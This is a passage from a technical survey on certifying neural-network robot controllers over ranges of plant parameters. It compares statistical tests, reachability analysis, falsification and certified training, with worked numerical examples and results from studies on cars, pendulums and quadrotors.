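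The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten points per parameter, two parameters need 100 tests, six need a million, and the Minitaur's ten would need ten billion, which would take almost four months at a thousand simulations per second. Random draws do no better. If each of ten parameters is scaled to a range of width 1, it takes about 46 billion draws to be 99% confident that at least one lies within 0.05 of an interior worst value in every parameter.

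The Lipschitz constant must be proved separately. Comparing neighboring test results gives only the steepest change observed, and a steeper one may lie between two tests. A bound calculated from the equations can be far too large, because the bounds for successive steps multiply. In the one-line example, bounding the plant and the policy separately allows a small change in the state to grow by a factor of 3.3 per step, or about 23 billion over 20 steps, although the change actually shrinks. Contact can rule out any finite constant, because the outcome jumps when a small change in mass decides whether a foot clears a step or catches on it.

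Random samples can also estimate a whole reachable set. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, draw inputs from an allowed set, simulate each one, take the smallest convex set that contains all the results, and enlarge it by a chosen distance *w* in every direction. The inputs can be initial states, plant parameters or both. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the enlarged set contains the entire reachable set, so that no violation remains outside it. Three conditions apply:

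- The engineer knows a Lipschitz constant *L* for the map from inputs to results.
- Draws have at least a known probability Λ of landing within *w*/(2*L*) of any given point on the boundary of the input set.
- The boundary of the reachable set comes entirely from the boundary of the input set.

The proof covers the input boundary with *D* balls of radius *w*/(2*L*). After *M* draws, a given ball is empty with probability at most (1 − Λ)^*M*, so at least one ball is empty with probability at most *D*(1 − Λ)^*M*. If every ball contains a draw, each boundary input is within *w*/*L* of a simulated one, so its result is within *w* of a simulated result and the enlargement covers it.

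The last condition can fail even in the one-line plant. If *x* starts at 1 and *b* ranges over [0.5, 1.4], the deviation after two steps is (1.2 − 1.5*b*)². This is 0.2025 at *b* = 0.5 and 0.81 at *b* = 1.4, but zero at *b* = 0.8, inside the interval. Draws from the two ends alone would therefore miss every deviation below 0.2025, unless *w* is large enough to cover them.

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a linear plant with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. With *w* = 0.02 and *L* = 1, they needed 1,400 draws on the boundary of the initial set for a failure probability of at most 0.01%. A formal tool gave looser sets, and the looseness grew at each step, which does not happen with simulated runs. However, the number of balls *D* grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a difficulty the method shares with grids.

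They also applied it to an interval of plant parameters. A robot floating on a nearly flat table had a mass between 10 and 18 kg, and the table's tilt exerted a small unknown force on it. A planning controller estimated the reachable sets from 1,000 samples, ten times a second, and steered the robot safely past obstacles. A version that assumed a mass of 14 kg and no tilt hit an obstacle. The controller was not a neural network, and the experiment mainly shows that the method is fast enough to use during operation; it is a weaker test of the theorem.

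### Training and testing in one loop

Statistical verification has recently become part of training. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) alternate between improving a policy and testing it on random scenarios, and they feed any failures back into training. They report that this takes more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) extend the method to also enlarge the region in which the policy passes. They describe policies trained with this extension, Curr-ES, as "formally verified", but the verification is statistical.

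Curr-ES starts from a region that a classical calculation can certify. The researchers approximate the plant by a linear model, design a linear controller, and find a Lyapunov function whose level set is an ellipsoid of safe initial states. They then train a neural policy with an *evolution strategy*, which adds random changes to the network's weights, simulates complete runs with each changed network, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored better. Training concentrates on the scenarios with the worst rewards or constraint violations.

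Once the policy satisfies the constraints in all its training scenarios, the program tests it on new ones, each with an initial state drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid and a random disturbance. The policy fails a scenario if it breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward. With *ε* = *δ* = 1%, passing the test gives 99% confidence that the policy's violation probability is at most 1% over a fixed horizon. The program then stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops stretching that axis. The search ends when the program can't stretch any axis further.

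Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and on a quadrotor drone with twelve. The final regions were 6.14 and 224.04 times as large, respectively, as the ones certified with the linear model. The method maximizes volume. If these figures are volume ratios, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, and most of the difference between the ratios comes from the number of dimensions.

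They compared the policies with four versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, all trained with domain randomization. One version adds a Lyapunov function to the reward, one penalizes constraint violations, and one learns a correction to the linear controller. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each policy broke a safety constraint.

| Policy | Cart and pole: initial region | Cart and pole: enlarged region | Quadrotor: initial region | Quadrotor: enlarged region |
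|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES, with or without training noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with Lyapunov reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with constraint penalty | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

The zeros mean that no sampled scenario failed, so the 1% bound applies. All the SAC policies had converged to similar average returns, yet they broke constraints in 2.55% to 54.05% of scenarios, as one might expect when training optimizes an average. The comparison is uneven, though, because Curr-ES trained on the same regions that the test sampled and used 1,000 processor cores for 2.5 hours on the cart and 14 hours on the quadrotor. The SAC policies trained on a single core for about 4 hours on the cart and 10 hours on the quadrotor. So the results don't show how much of the difference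 comes from domain randomization.

The 99% confidence applies to a single test. Curr-ES tests many policies on many regions and keeps the largest region that passes, and the paper describes no correction for this. Each test also draws its starts uniformly from a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid. On average, about 72% of them fall in the outermost tenth of the radius and only 0.02% in the inner half, where a drone near hover would normally start, so most of the tested starts are difficult. A test of 459 draws has about an 89% chance of including no start from the inner half. It could then miss a fault confined to those starts, although runs from farther out usually pass through the same states and may expose it.

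Curcio and colleagues tested only the linear controller and the two Curr-ES policies on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing on the machine. One of the Curr-ES policies had trained with noise in its observations and actions. Without the fan, this noise-trained policy settled the cart from three starting positions in 58 to 85 control steps of 0.02 seconds, while the linear controller took 953 to 1,000 steps in runs of 1,000. With the fan, the noise-trained policy took 62 to 86 steps. On the quadrotor, the noise-trained policy had the lowest average tracking error in both conditions, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on. No SAC policy ran on the machines, so these tests do not show whether the violation rates in simulation predict failures on hardware.

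The researchers also propose using the size of the verified region to measure how ready a policy is for deployment. To support this, they tested policies from the first stage of training, before the region had grown. The cart policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the cart, and both quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator. But these policies had also trained for less time, so the smaller region may not be why they failed. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses the same combination of evolution strategy and statistical tests, partly because scoring complete runs still works at high control rates, where successive states are almost identical.

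The verified region in Curr-ES is a set of initial states. The scenarios vary the starting state and, for the noise-trained policy, the noise during the run, but the reported regions do not cover ranges of mass, friction or delay. An engineer could include mass and friction by drawing a value of each for every scenario, and 459 passing draws would still be enough for the same *ε* and *δ*. The bound would then apply to the chosen distribution of masses and frictions, and a small part of the range could still fail.

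## Why do training ranges and certified intervals differ in practice?

An engineer who randomized a robot's mass within 10% of nominal during training can enter the same interval into a verifier. But the interval doesn't specify whether the mass may change during a run, how it combines with other parameters, which equations it enters, or what the policy has to achieve. Training and verification often differ on these points.

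### Constant or changing parameters

Most training programs hold physical parameters constant during a run. In a drone experiment, *GzDRL* (2026) scales mass, inertia and motor time constants by independent factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and changes them only at resets, every ten episodes. *Ada-BFM* (2026), on humanoid robots, samples friction and center of mass once, when the simulation starts, and camera delay at the start of each episode. Pushes vary within an episode, but floor friction stays constant throughout a run.

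A reachability calculation can treat an unknown parameter as constant or as changing over time. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a car whose turning rate is unknown. If the rate is constant, the car can only follow a straight line or an arc of a circle. If the rate can change at any time, the car can also weave, and the tool has to enclose many more paths. In the polynomials of the reachability section, the tool keeps the same symbol *β* from step to step for a constant parameter and introduces a new symbol at every step for a changing one.

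For the stability of the one-line plant the choice makes no difference, because if every gain in the interval shrinks the deviation, so does every sequence of gains. With two state variables it can matter a great deal. Modares (2026), in *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization*, gives this example, with a parameter *η* between 0 and 1:

next *x* = 0.4*x* + (1 − *η*)*y*, next *y* = *ηx* + 0.4*y*.

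For a constant *η*, the long-run growth factor per step is 0.4 + √(*η*(1 − *η*)), which is at most 0.9, so the system is stable at every fixed value. But the state grows if *η* alternates between 1 and 0. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the state is (0.4, 1) after one step, (1.16, 0.4) after two, and (1.51, 0.53) after four. In the long run, each pair of steps multiplies the state by about 1.30, the *spectral radius* (largest absolute value of the eigenvalues) of the matrix for the two steps combined. The deviation passes from *x* to *y* when *η* = 1 and back when *η* = 0. A constant *η* at either end allows only one of these transfers, so the deviation dies out.

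No single Lyapunov function can work for the whole interval, because it would also have to shrink at every step of the alternating sequence. Modares therefore splits the interval at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 into four cells, each with its own function. In the first cell, for example, the function is the larger of 0.595|*x*| and |*y*|. Each function decreases by at least 0.5% per step throughout its cell, so together they prove stability for every constant *η* from 0 to 1. Stability is also proved when *η* changes within one cell, but not when it moves between cells.

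In this example, a certified interval centered on 0.5 can be 1 wide if *η* is constant, but must be less than 0.6 wide if *η* can change freely. As long as *η* stays strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, the sum *x*² + *y*² shrinks at every step, whatever the sequence of values. But if *η* alternates between exactly 0.2 and 0.8, the state does not die out.

The version an engineer needs depends on the parameter. A link's mass is practically constant, but floor friction can change from one footstep to the next. A battery's voltage falls slowly, so it fits a case in between, with a limit on the rate of change like the one Niloy and colleagues assumed for their weakening motor.

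### Boxes and distributions

Some training distributions are unbounded, but a reachability tool needs finite limits. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a robot's readings of its own joints, drawn afresh at every control step. If the limits are set at ±0.15, the proof leaves out about five in every 2,000 draws. It is also much more demanding than the training in one respect, because it covers noise that stays at +0.15 for the whole run, which random draws practically never produce.

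An engineer can choose the limit from measured errors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* for an aircraft that steers along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, set bounds that contained a chosen share of them, and calculated the worst possible sequence of errors within those bounds. For bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft stayed on the runway for the full 20 seconds.

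The remaining 0.32% lie outside the guarantee. If the aircraft used ten images a second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of including at least one such image. A single larger error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not rule that out.

A box can also include combinations of parameter values that no real robot could have. In any rigid body, the largest of the three principal moments of inertia is at most the sum of the other two. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) models a quadrotor with moments of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 kg m², which is exactly at this limit, as for a flat plate. If an engineer varied each moment independently by up to 10%, half of the resulting box would be physically impossible. A failure in that half would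 narrow the certified set even though no real robot could fail that way.

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* that physically impossible bodies can also destabilize the simulation during training and lead to failures on the real robot. Ten numbers describe the mass, center of mass and inertia of each link. Xue and colleagues combine them in a 4-by-4 matrix and transform that matrix in a way that always yields a possible body, instead of changing the numbers directly. A verifier could use the same coordinates to define its parameter set, although its equations would become more complicated.

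### Different equations

Controllers are usually trained in a simulator that calculates contacts, but verified using equations that the verification tool can handle. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) left sideways slip out of their model of a small racing car because most verification tools did not support the arctangent in the slip formula. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at the car's low speed of about 2.4 meters per second. But the model has no coefficient of tire friction, so an engineer could not use it to certify an interval for friction.

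One remedy is to bound the difference between the two sets of equations. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network on the differences between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and prove that its bound also holds at states they did not sample. A designer can then work with the simple model and allow for differences up to that bound. They demonstrate the method on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. The guarantee covers the simulator, so how well it applies to the real machine depends on the simulator's accuracy.

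A controller that outperforms another in simulation can do worse on the real machine. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* compares policies trained from scratch with policies that learn a correction to a model-based controller. The corrected controllers did better than the policies trained from scratch in a detailed simulator that differed little from the model, but worse in real-world tests.

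### Memory and large networks

Memory lets a policy handle a wider range of parameters, but it makes verification harder because the verifier must treat every remembered value as a state variable, as it does with a delayed action.

The humanoid policy of Xue and colleagues has far more inputs than the controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, which have at most 12. At each step it receives 102 numbers about the robot's motion and its previous action, and it keeps five steps of them, or 510 numbers in all. A graph network or a Transformer processes this input, and another network estimates quantities that the sensors do not measure. *ContractionPPO* (2026) still calls certified walking control for such high-dimensional systems a challenge, and notes that policies trained with heavy domain randomization lack formal guarantees.

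An engineer may verify a smaller network in place of the one that runs on the robot. The certified interval then applies only to the smaller network, and the one on the robot may actually be safe over a different set of parameter values.

### Different requirements

Ivanov and colleagues trained the racing car with a reward of 10 for every step without a crash, a small penalty for sharp steering outside the turns, and a penalty of 100 for a crash. They tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 meters of a wall. A car that passes a wall at 0.2 meters violates this property but does not crash, so it can still earn a high return.

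Success and safety can also respond differently to the same change, so the measured sim-to-real gap can depend on which one is compared. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials with a wheeled robot in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, while the safety rate stayed at about 99%.

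The two methods may also consider different starting states and durations. Tsai and colleagues' quadrotor task lasts 10 seconds and starts with position errors of at most 5 centimeters. Their certificate has no time limit and would still hold if all the initial errors were almost 30 times as large, but it covers only one mass and no delay.

Even tests after training may use different conditions from the training itself. In *Whole-Body Dexterity*, Mc Gartoll, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids to hold objects of random mass and friction while random forces acted on the objects. For evaluation, they kept the random masses and frictions but left out the forces.

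### Did the controller fail, or the tool?

Even if the engineer resolves all these differences, the certified interval may still be narrower than the training range. Either the policy fails at the uncertified values, or it is safe there but the verification tool is too coarse to prove it. More computation can help only if the policy is safe at those values.

Falsification helps to distinguish gains that are unstable from gains that are stable but that the tool failed to certify. In the one-line plant, the tool certified gains from 0.5 to 1.4 and left the values up to 1.5 undecided. At *b* = 1.48, a simulation produces a deviation that grows by 2% per step. This run is a *counterexample*, so no sound tool will certify that gain for stability. At *b* = 1.45, every simulated deviation shrinks, so splitting the interval more finely there is worthwhile. The absence of a counterexample is only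 weak evidence of stability, because a search can miss one.

Random simulation is a weak way to search for failures when the uncertainty can change over time. Lin and colleagues studied a rover that estimates its position in the dark. From each starting state on a grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many starting states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a collision, even though the results settled after about a tenth of the runs. Their reachability method calculates that sequence, and an engineer can replay it in simulation to confirm the failure.

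They also compared their method with NNV, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, on the same neural network, rover and error bounds. NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Both sets are over-approximations, so most of NNV's set at the longer horizon was safe. However, their more precise method solves an equation on a grid with 100 points for each state variable. That requires a million points for the rover's three variables and would require 10²⁴ for a quadrotor's twelve.

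A check that takes less computation is to compare the tool's sets with simulated runs. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) simulates runs from 64 starting states in each initial set, draws a box around the results at every step, and compares the box's volume with that of the computed reachable set. If the two volumes are similar and the computed set touches the unsafe region, the controller is more likely than the tool to be the cause. For a quadrotor over long horizons, some sets computed in continuous time became infinitely large, which suggests that the tool was the cause.

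The search for failures must allow the same uncertainty as the proof. In Modares's example, an engineer who simulates only constant values of *η* will never find a failure. If a tool that allows *η* to change then fails to certify the interval, the engineer may wrongly blame the tool, even though the alternating sequence is a real counterexample. If a policy fails in the contact simulator at a certified parameter value, the tool may still be correct. The likely cause is one of the differences described above, such as an effect missing from the verifier's equations.

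### A racing car with reflective walls

Three studies tested controllers under conditions not covered by the controllers' guarantees. In the racing-car study, a neural network steered the car through hallways with right-angle turns, using distances to the walls measured by a laser sensor (LiDAR).

The guarantee covered every starting position in a 20-centimeter range across the hallway for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. The car's constants and throttle were fixed, and the model assumed that every ray returned the exact distance to the wall. The guarantee did not cover errors in those distances, missing rays or changes in the car itself.

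The tool, Verisig, had to split the starting range into pieces between 0.1 and 0.5 centimeters wide. When the car's position is uncertain, a LiDAR ray could hit more than one wall. Verisig must follow every combination, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays. With 21 rays, Verisig verified ten of twelve networks and did not finish the other two. With 41, it completed 98 of the 100 pieces for one network, and with 61 it verified none. The neural network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time, and the car and LiDAR model for the rest.

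Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, in a hallway with the modeled dimensions. The ten verified networks avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered, but in only 64 with them uncovered. A reflected ray does not return, so the car gets a reading as if there were no wall in that direction. Verification did not predict which networks would avoid crashing despite these false readings. One verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one that Verisig could not verify was safe in eight of ten.

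Simulation reproduced the problem when the researchers removed five rays at random near the turn. The network that always crashed in the uncovered hallway was safe in 24% of these simulations, and two that had been safe in nine of ten real runs were safe in 75% and 83%. The failures therefore came largely from missing rays, which the model did not include. The researchers could not train a network that was robust to them, even though they randomized the initial conditions and added measurement noise.

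### A multicopter with delayed sensors

Tsai and colleagues obtain their guarantee by restricting the policy, a neural network, to selecting one of 81 simple feedback controllers every 0.1 seconds. All 81 share one Lyapunov function, so the quadrotor's tracking error stays within set limits whatever order the network selects them in. Modares's example has no such common certificate, but there the plant varies, while here only the controller does.

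The guarantee covers arbitrary switching and a large set of initial errors, but only for the exact nominal model with motors that never reach their limits. It does not cover delay, changes in mass, inertia or motor strength, or the wind and sensor noise in the tests. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on another library of 81 individually stable controllers, for which they found no common quadratic function. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that stayed physically safe, then the percentage that reached the target on time.

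| Condition | One fixed certified controller | Policy with certified library | Policy with uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind, 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Changed mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 60 ms delay | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
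| Changed plant, 1.5 m/s wind, noise and 60 ms delay | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The guarantee covers only the nominal row. The certified library still kept the drone safe in every run at a delay of 60 milliseconds, or three control updates, but no policy did so at 100 milliseconds. The limit on tolerated delay therefore lies between 60 and 100 milliseconds, and the certificate does not show where.

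The common Lyapunov function may not explain the contrast with the uncertified library. The fastest controllers in the uncertified library were designed to respond 60% faster than the middle setting, compared with 20% in the certified library, and faster controllers generally tolerate less delay. In the one-line plant with one step of delay, for example, the policy *u* = −*kx* is stable only if *kb* is below 1, so a larger *k* works for a smaller range of gains *b*.

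### A drone that is 5% lighter

The guarantee in the third study is statistical. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, add a *safety filter* to a learned policy. The filter predicts each action's effect and changes the action as little as possible to keep selected quantities, such as altitude, within limits. It uses a Koopman model, which describes nonlinear motion with approximately linear equations in a larger set of variables. A safety margin allows for prediction errors.

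The certification test runs a finished controller for 300 new episodes. If at most eight are unsafe, the test concludes with 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most 5%. This result applies to one fixed controller and one distribution of episodes. In the main tests, that distribution used random starting states and the nominal dynamics, so the guarantee did not cover any change in mass.

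All five main policies for stabilizing a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor passed, and they had no unsafe episodes in the nominal tests with the filter's original margin. With the same margin, 26% of episodes were unsafe when the quadrotor was 5% lighter than nominal, and all were unsafe when it was 5% heavier. The simulator limits thrust to within 10% of the level needed to hover at nominal weight, so 5% of extra weight uses up half of the extra thrust available.

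To look for the cause, Kushwaha and Biron replaced the Koopman model in the filter with the simulator's own nominal equations. For the lighter drone, unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%, so most of those failures came from the learned model. For the heavier drone, the replacement made no difference, and they attribute the failures to the added weight and limited thrust. Safe flight was still possible at that weight, however. With larger margins, chosen in a later experiment, only 0% to 16% of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe.

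"Unsafe" here refers only to breaking a limit that the filter protects. In the nominal stabilization test, no episode broke a protected limit, but the drone exceeded other limits, such as those on velocity or angle, in 6.3% of time steps.

The later experiment included the perturbations in the conditions that the guarantee covers. Each episode used one of six conditions, chosen at random: nominal, lighter, heavier, delayed, with biased actions, or with a downward force. Of 20 quadrotor policies, 19 passed the test at the 5% level. Since the heavier drone appears in only one episode in six, a 5% bound on the overall failure rate would by itself allow that drone to fail in 30% of its episodes.

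## Can a controller be certified over the range it was trained on?

A single failure rate for a whole range can hide a part where the policy fails often, as happened with the heavier drone. An engineer can avoid this by dividing the training range into cells and reaching a verdict on each one. Every cell needs the same plant model, property and horizon, and the same assumption about whether parameters can change during a run. The procedure has five steps:

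1. Divide the training range into cells, such as ten equal intervals.
2. Search each cell for a parameter value at which the policy fails. If the search finds one, mark the cell *falsified*.
3. Run the verifier on the other cells. Mark a cell *certified* if the proof succeeds and *undecided* if it doesn't.
4. Split the undecided cells and repeat steps 2 and 3 until none is left or the computing time runs out.
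5. Report the certified, falsified and undecided shares of the range.

A falsified cell contains at least one failing value, but its other values may be safe, so wide falsified cells are worth splitting too. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VERAPAK, a neural-network verifier that works through a queue of boxes in a similar way. When it finds a counterexample, it divides the box to isolate the failure in one of the pieces. Its boxes contain network inputs, but the same loop works for plant parameters.

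In the one-line plant with *u* = −1.5*x*, the verifier has already certified nine of the ten cells of [0.5, 1.5] for stability. It counts the tenth, [1.4, 1.5], as falsified because the loop is unstable at *b* = 1.5. Splitting that cell in half extends the certified interval to [0.5, 1.45], leaving 95% of the range certified and 5% falsified. A third of the falsified piece is actually stable, since the true limit is 1.467. Two more splits raise the certified share to 96.25%, close to the 96.67% of the range that is stable.

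The certification result depends on the tool as well as the policy. The crude interval calculation from the section on reachability tools certifies none of the ten cells, leaving 90% of the range undecided and 10% falsified. An engineer who reported both shares as "not certified" could not tell that most of the failure to certify comes from the tool.

The falsified part of the range needs a different policy. Lowering the feedback gain from 1.5 to 1.4 changes the multiplier to 1.2 − 1.4*b*, which runs from 0.5 at the bottom of the range to −0.9 at the top. All ten cells now pass, and the certified interval contains the whole training range, but the controller corrects deviations slightly more slowly when actuators are weak. At *b* = 0.5, each step leaves 50% of the deviation instead of 45%.

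Certifying only part of a range is useful for plant parameters, but often not for states. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) divides a region of states into boxes and calculates the largest one-step change in a Lyapunov function over each box. The region is certified only if this change is negative in every box, because a trajectory can move between boxes. A constant parameter stays in its cell, so a certificate for that cell holds even if other cells are not certified. If the parameter can change cells during a run, separate certificates may not be enough, as the two-by-two example showed.

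Random draws can estimate the shares but can't certify a cell. *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems* (2026) calls a region of controller settings a "verified region" if at least 95% of 1,500 random draws pass, but warns that untested settings inside it may fail.

### The cost of more parameters

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as does the number of test points in a grid. Splitting only where necessary saves work in the interior of the safe set, but cells along the boundary must still be split. In the one-line plant, the upper limit is a single point, so only one cell contains it at each stage. With *n* parameters, the limit is a surface of dimension *n* − 1. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells along it by about 2^(*n*−1), which is 2 for two parameters and 512 for ten.

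The splitting rule also affects the number of boxes to check. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) halves an undecided box along every dimension at once, which turns one ten-dimensional box into 1,024. Halving only the most useful dimension produces two boxes per split, but finding that dimension takes extra computation.

Even with two dimensions, a large share of the state space can remain undecided. Akinwande and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Cai, Fan and Bak divided a state space into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each. For one image-based controller, 38.7% of the cells were neither falsified nor proved safe. Some of these cells can be proved safe without analyzing the network, because the controller's output always lies between 0 and 1 and even the worst outputs in that range could not bring the system to the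 unsafe region. For other cells, Akinwande and colleagues bound the controller and plant together, one step at a time.

### Adding failures to training

The most direct way to remove falsified cells is to train on the failures. A search finds parameter values at which the policy fails, the engineer adds them to the training set, and training and search alternate until the search finds no more failures. Curr-ES uses a similar loop, followed by a statistical test instead of a proof.

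In the one-line plant, the search returns *b* = 1.5. A policy *u* = −*kx* stabilizes the plant at this gain only if *k* is below 1.467, and any *k* between 0.4 and 1.467 stabilizes it over the whole training range. One counterexample is therefore enough to correct the policy. But training might stop at *k* = 1.466, which only just removes the counterexample and still leaves 99.9% of the deviation after each step at *b* = 1.5. Proving stability with the Lipschitz rule from the section on random tests would then take 735 evenly spaced test gains, compared with nine for *k* = 1.4.

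The same difficulty appears with neural controllers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training on counterexamples corrects the policy at individual points but does not tighten the verifier's bounds between them. An earlier controller trained this way, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, took 8.9 hours to verify.

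### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB, trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function and includes the verifier's calculation in training. For each box of states, it calculates an upper bound on how badly any state in the box could violate the Lyapunov condition. If the bound is zero or less, every state in the box satisfies the condition. Training adjusts the weights to lower these bounds. It can do this because the bounding operations have gradients.

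After each pass through the training data, the program halves every box that still fails the check, along the dimension that reduces the training loss most. Another term in the loss keeps the certified region from shrinking to almost nothing, because a tiny region would satisfy the condition trivially. When training ends, the verifier starts from the boxes that training has split.

The table compares CT-BaB with the earlier counterexample method. The region is the volume of starting states from which the controller provably reaches the target.

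| Task | State variables | Earlier method: verification time | Earlier method: region | CT-BaB: verification time | CT-BaB: region | Boxes examined for CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 | 12 |
| Planar quadrotor, state measured | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 billion |

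In the last row, the region is 164 times larger, or about 1.9 times larger along each of the eight dimensions. Verification there reused the boxes from training, and without them it did not finish in 12 hours. Training took two hours. All these boxes divide the state space, with the plant parameters held fixed. An uncertain mass would add another dimension, and the last column suggests how much harder that could make verification.

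*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers systems driven by random noise, also refines its cells during training. It adds cells to a region when the loss there stops improving before the proof succeeds, and it merges neighboring cells that satisfy the constraint with enough margin, which limits how much their number grows.

For finite-horizon proofs, an engineer can penalize the size of the computed reachable sets. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, built a reachability tool whose output has gradients with respect to the network's weights. They train controllers to minimize

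*tracking error + λ · average of log(1 + total width of the computed sets)*,

where the total adds the widths over all state variables and time steps, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm keeps a few very large sets from dominating training.

Suppose the starting deviations in the one-line plant lie in [−1, 1] and the gains in [0.5, 1.5]. The exact reachable sets are smallest when *k* = 1.2, because the multiplier is then 0.6 at one end of the gain range and −0.6 at the other. A strong penalty would therefore move *k* from 1.5 toward 1.2 and certify the whole range with a wide margin. In general, though, a small reachable set can lie in an unsafe region, so the finished policy needs its own proof.

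Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random sets of starting states. The penalty made the computed sets much smaller but slightly reduced performance. But when they extended the quadrotor controller's horizon fivefold, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting ranges of the quadrotor's three angles reduced this to 24%. As with CT-BaB, the uncertainty was in the states, so the experiments don't show how much wider a certified interval of masses would become.

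Reachable sets can also guide training without certifying the result. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute a sequence of sets of states leading to a target. From any state in one set, some allowed action leads safely to the next. They train a network to steer toward the center of the next set, but they only have a statistical guarantee, because knowing that a safe action exists does not prove that the network will choose it.

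### Training the controller and its certificate together

A controller may be safe even if a particular Lyapunov function can't prove it. Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together lets each adjust to the other. Neural-NPV does this for a weakening motor, but without a completed proof. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) gives a proof for a pendulum whose actuator gain can lie anywhere within 25% of its nominal value.

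The model adds an unknown torque of up to 25% of the commanded torque, in either direction. The verifier represents this as 0.25 times the command times a number between −1 and 1. That number can change at every step, so the proof covers gains that vary during a run as well as constant ones. The controller is small, with two memory variables and eight neurons.

Each round of training searches for combinations of state and uncertainty that violate the certificate's conditions, then adjusts both networks to remove the violations. Another term in the training objective favors certificates that include states just outside the initial certified region. When the search has found no violations for several rounds, the program simulates runs from a larger box of states and extends the training region to cover the starting states whose runs converge. Finally, alpha-beta-CROWN looks for the largest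 level set in which the conditions provably hold.

The certified area in the table is the size of the set of starting angles and angular velocities from which the proof holds for the whole 25% interval. Its units are radians times radians per second.

| What was trained | Certified area | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; classical matrix-inequality proof | 0.8 | – | 2 seconds |
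| Nothing; alpha-beta-CROWN | 6.0 | – | 21 minutes |
| Certificate only | 7.1 | 7 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Controller and certificate | 8.1 | 19 minutes | 96 minutes |

Joint training enlarged the area by 35%, but most of the improvement over the classical proof came from the better verifier, which raised the area from 0.8 to 6.0 for the same controller. The width of the gain interval was fixed in advance, so the results show a larger set of starting states but don't show how much wider the interval could be.

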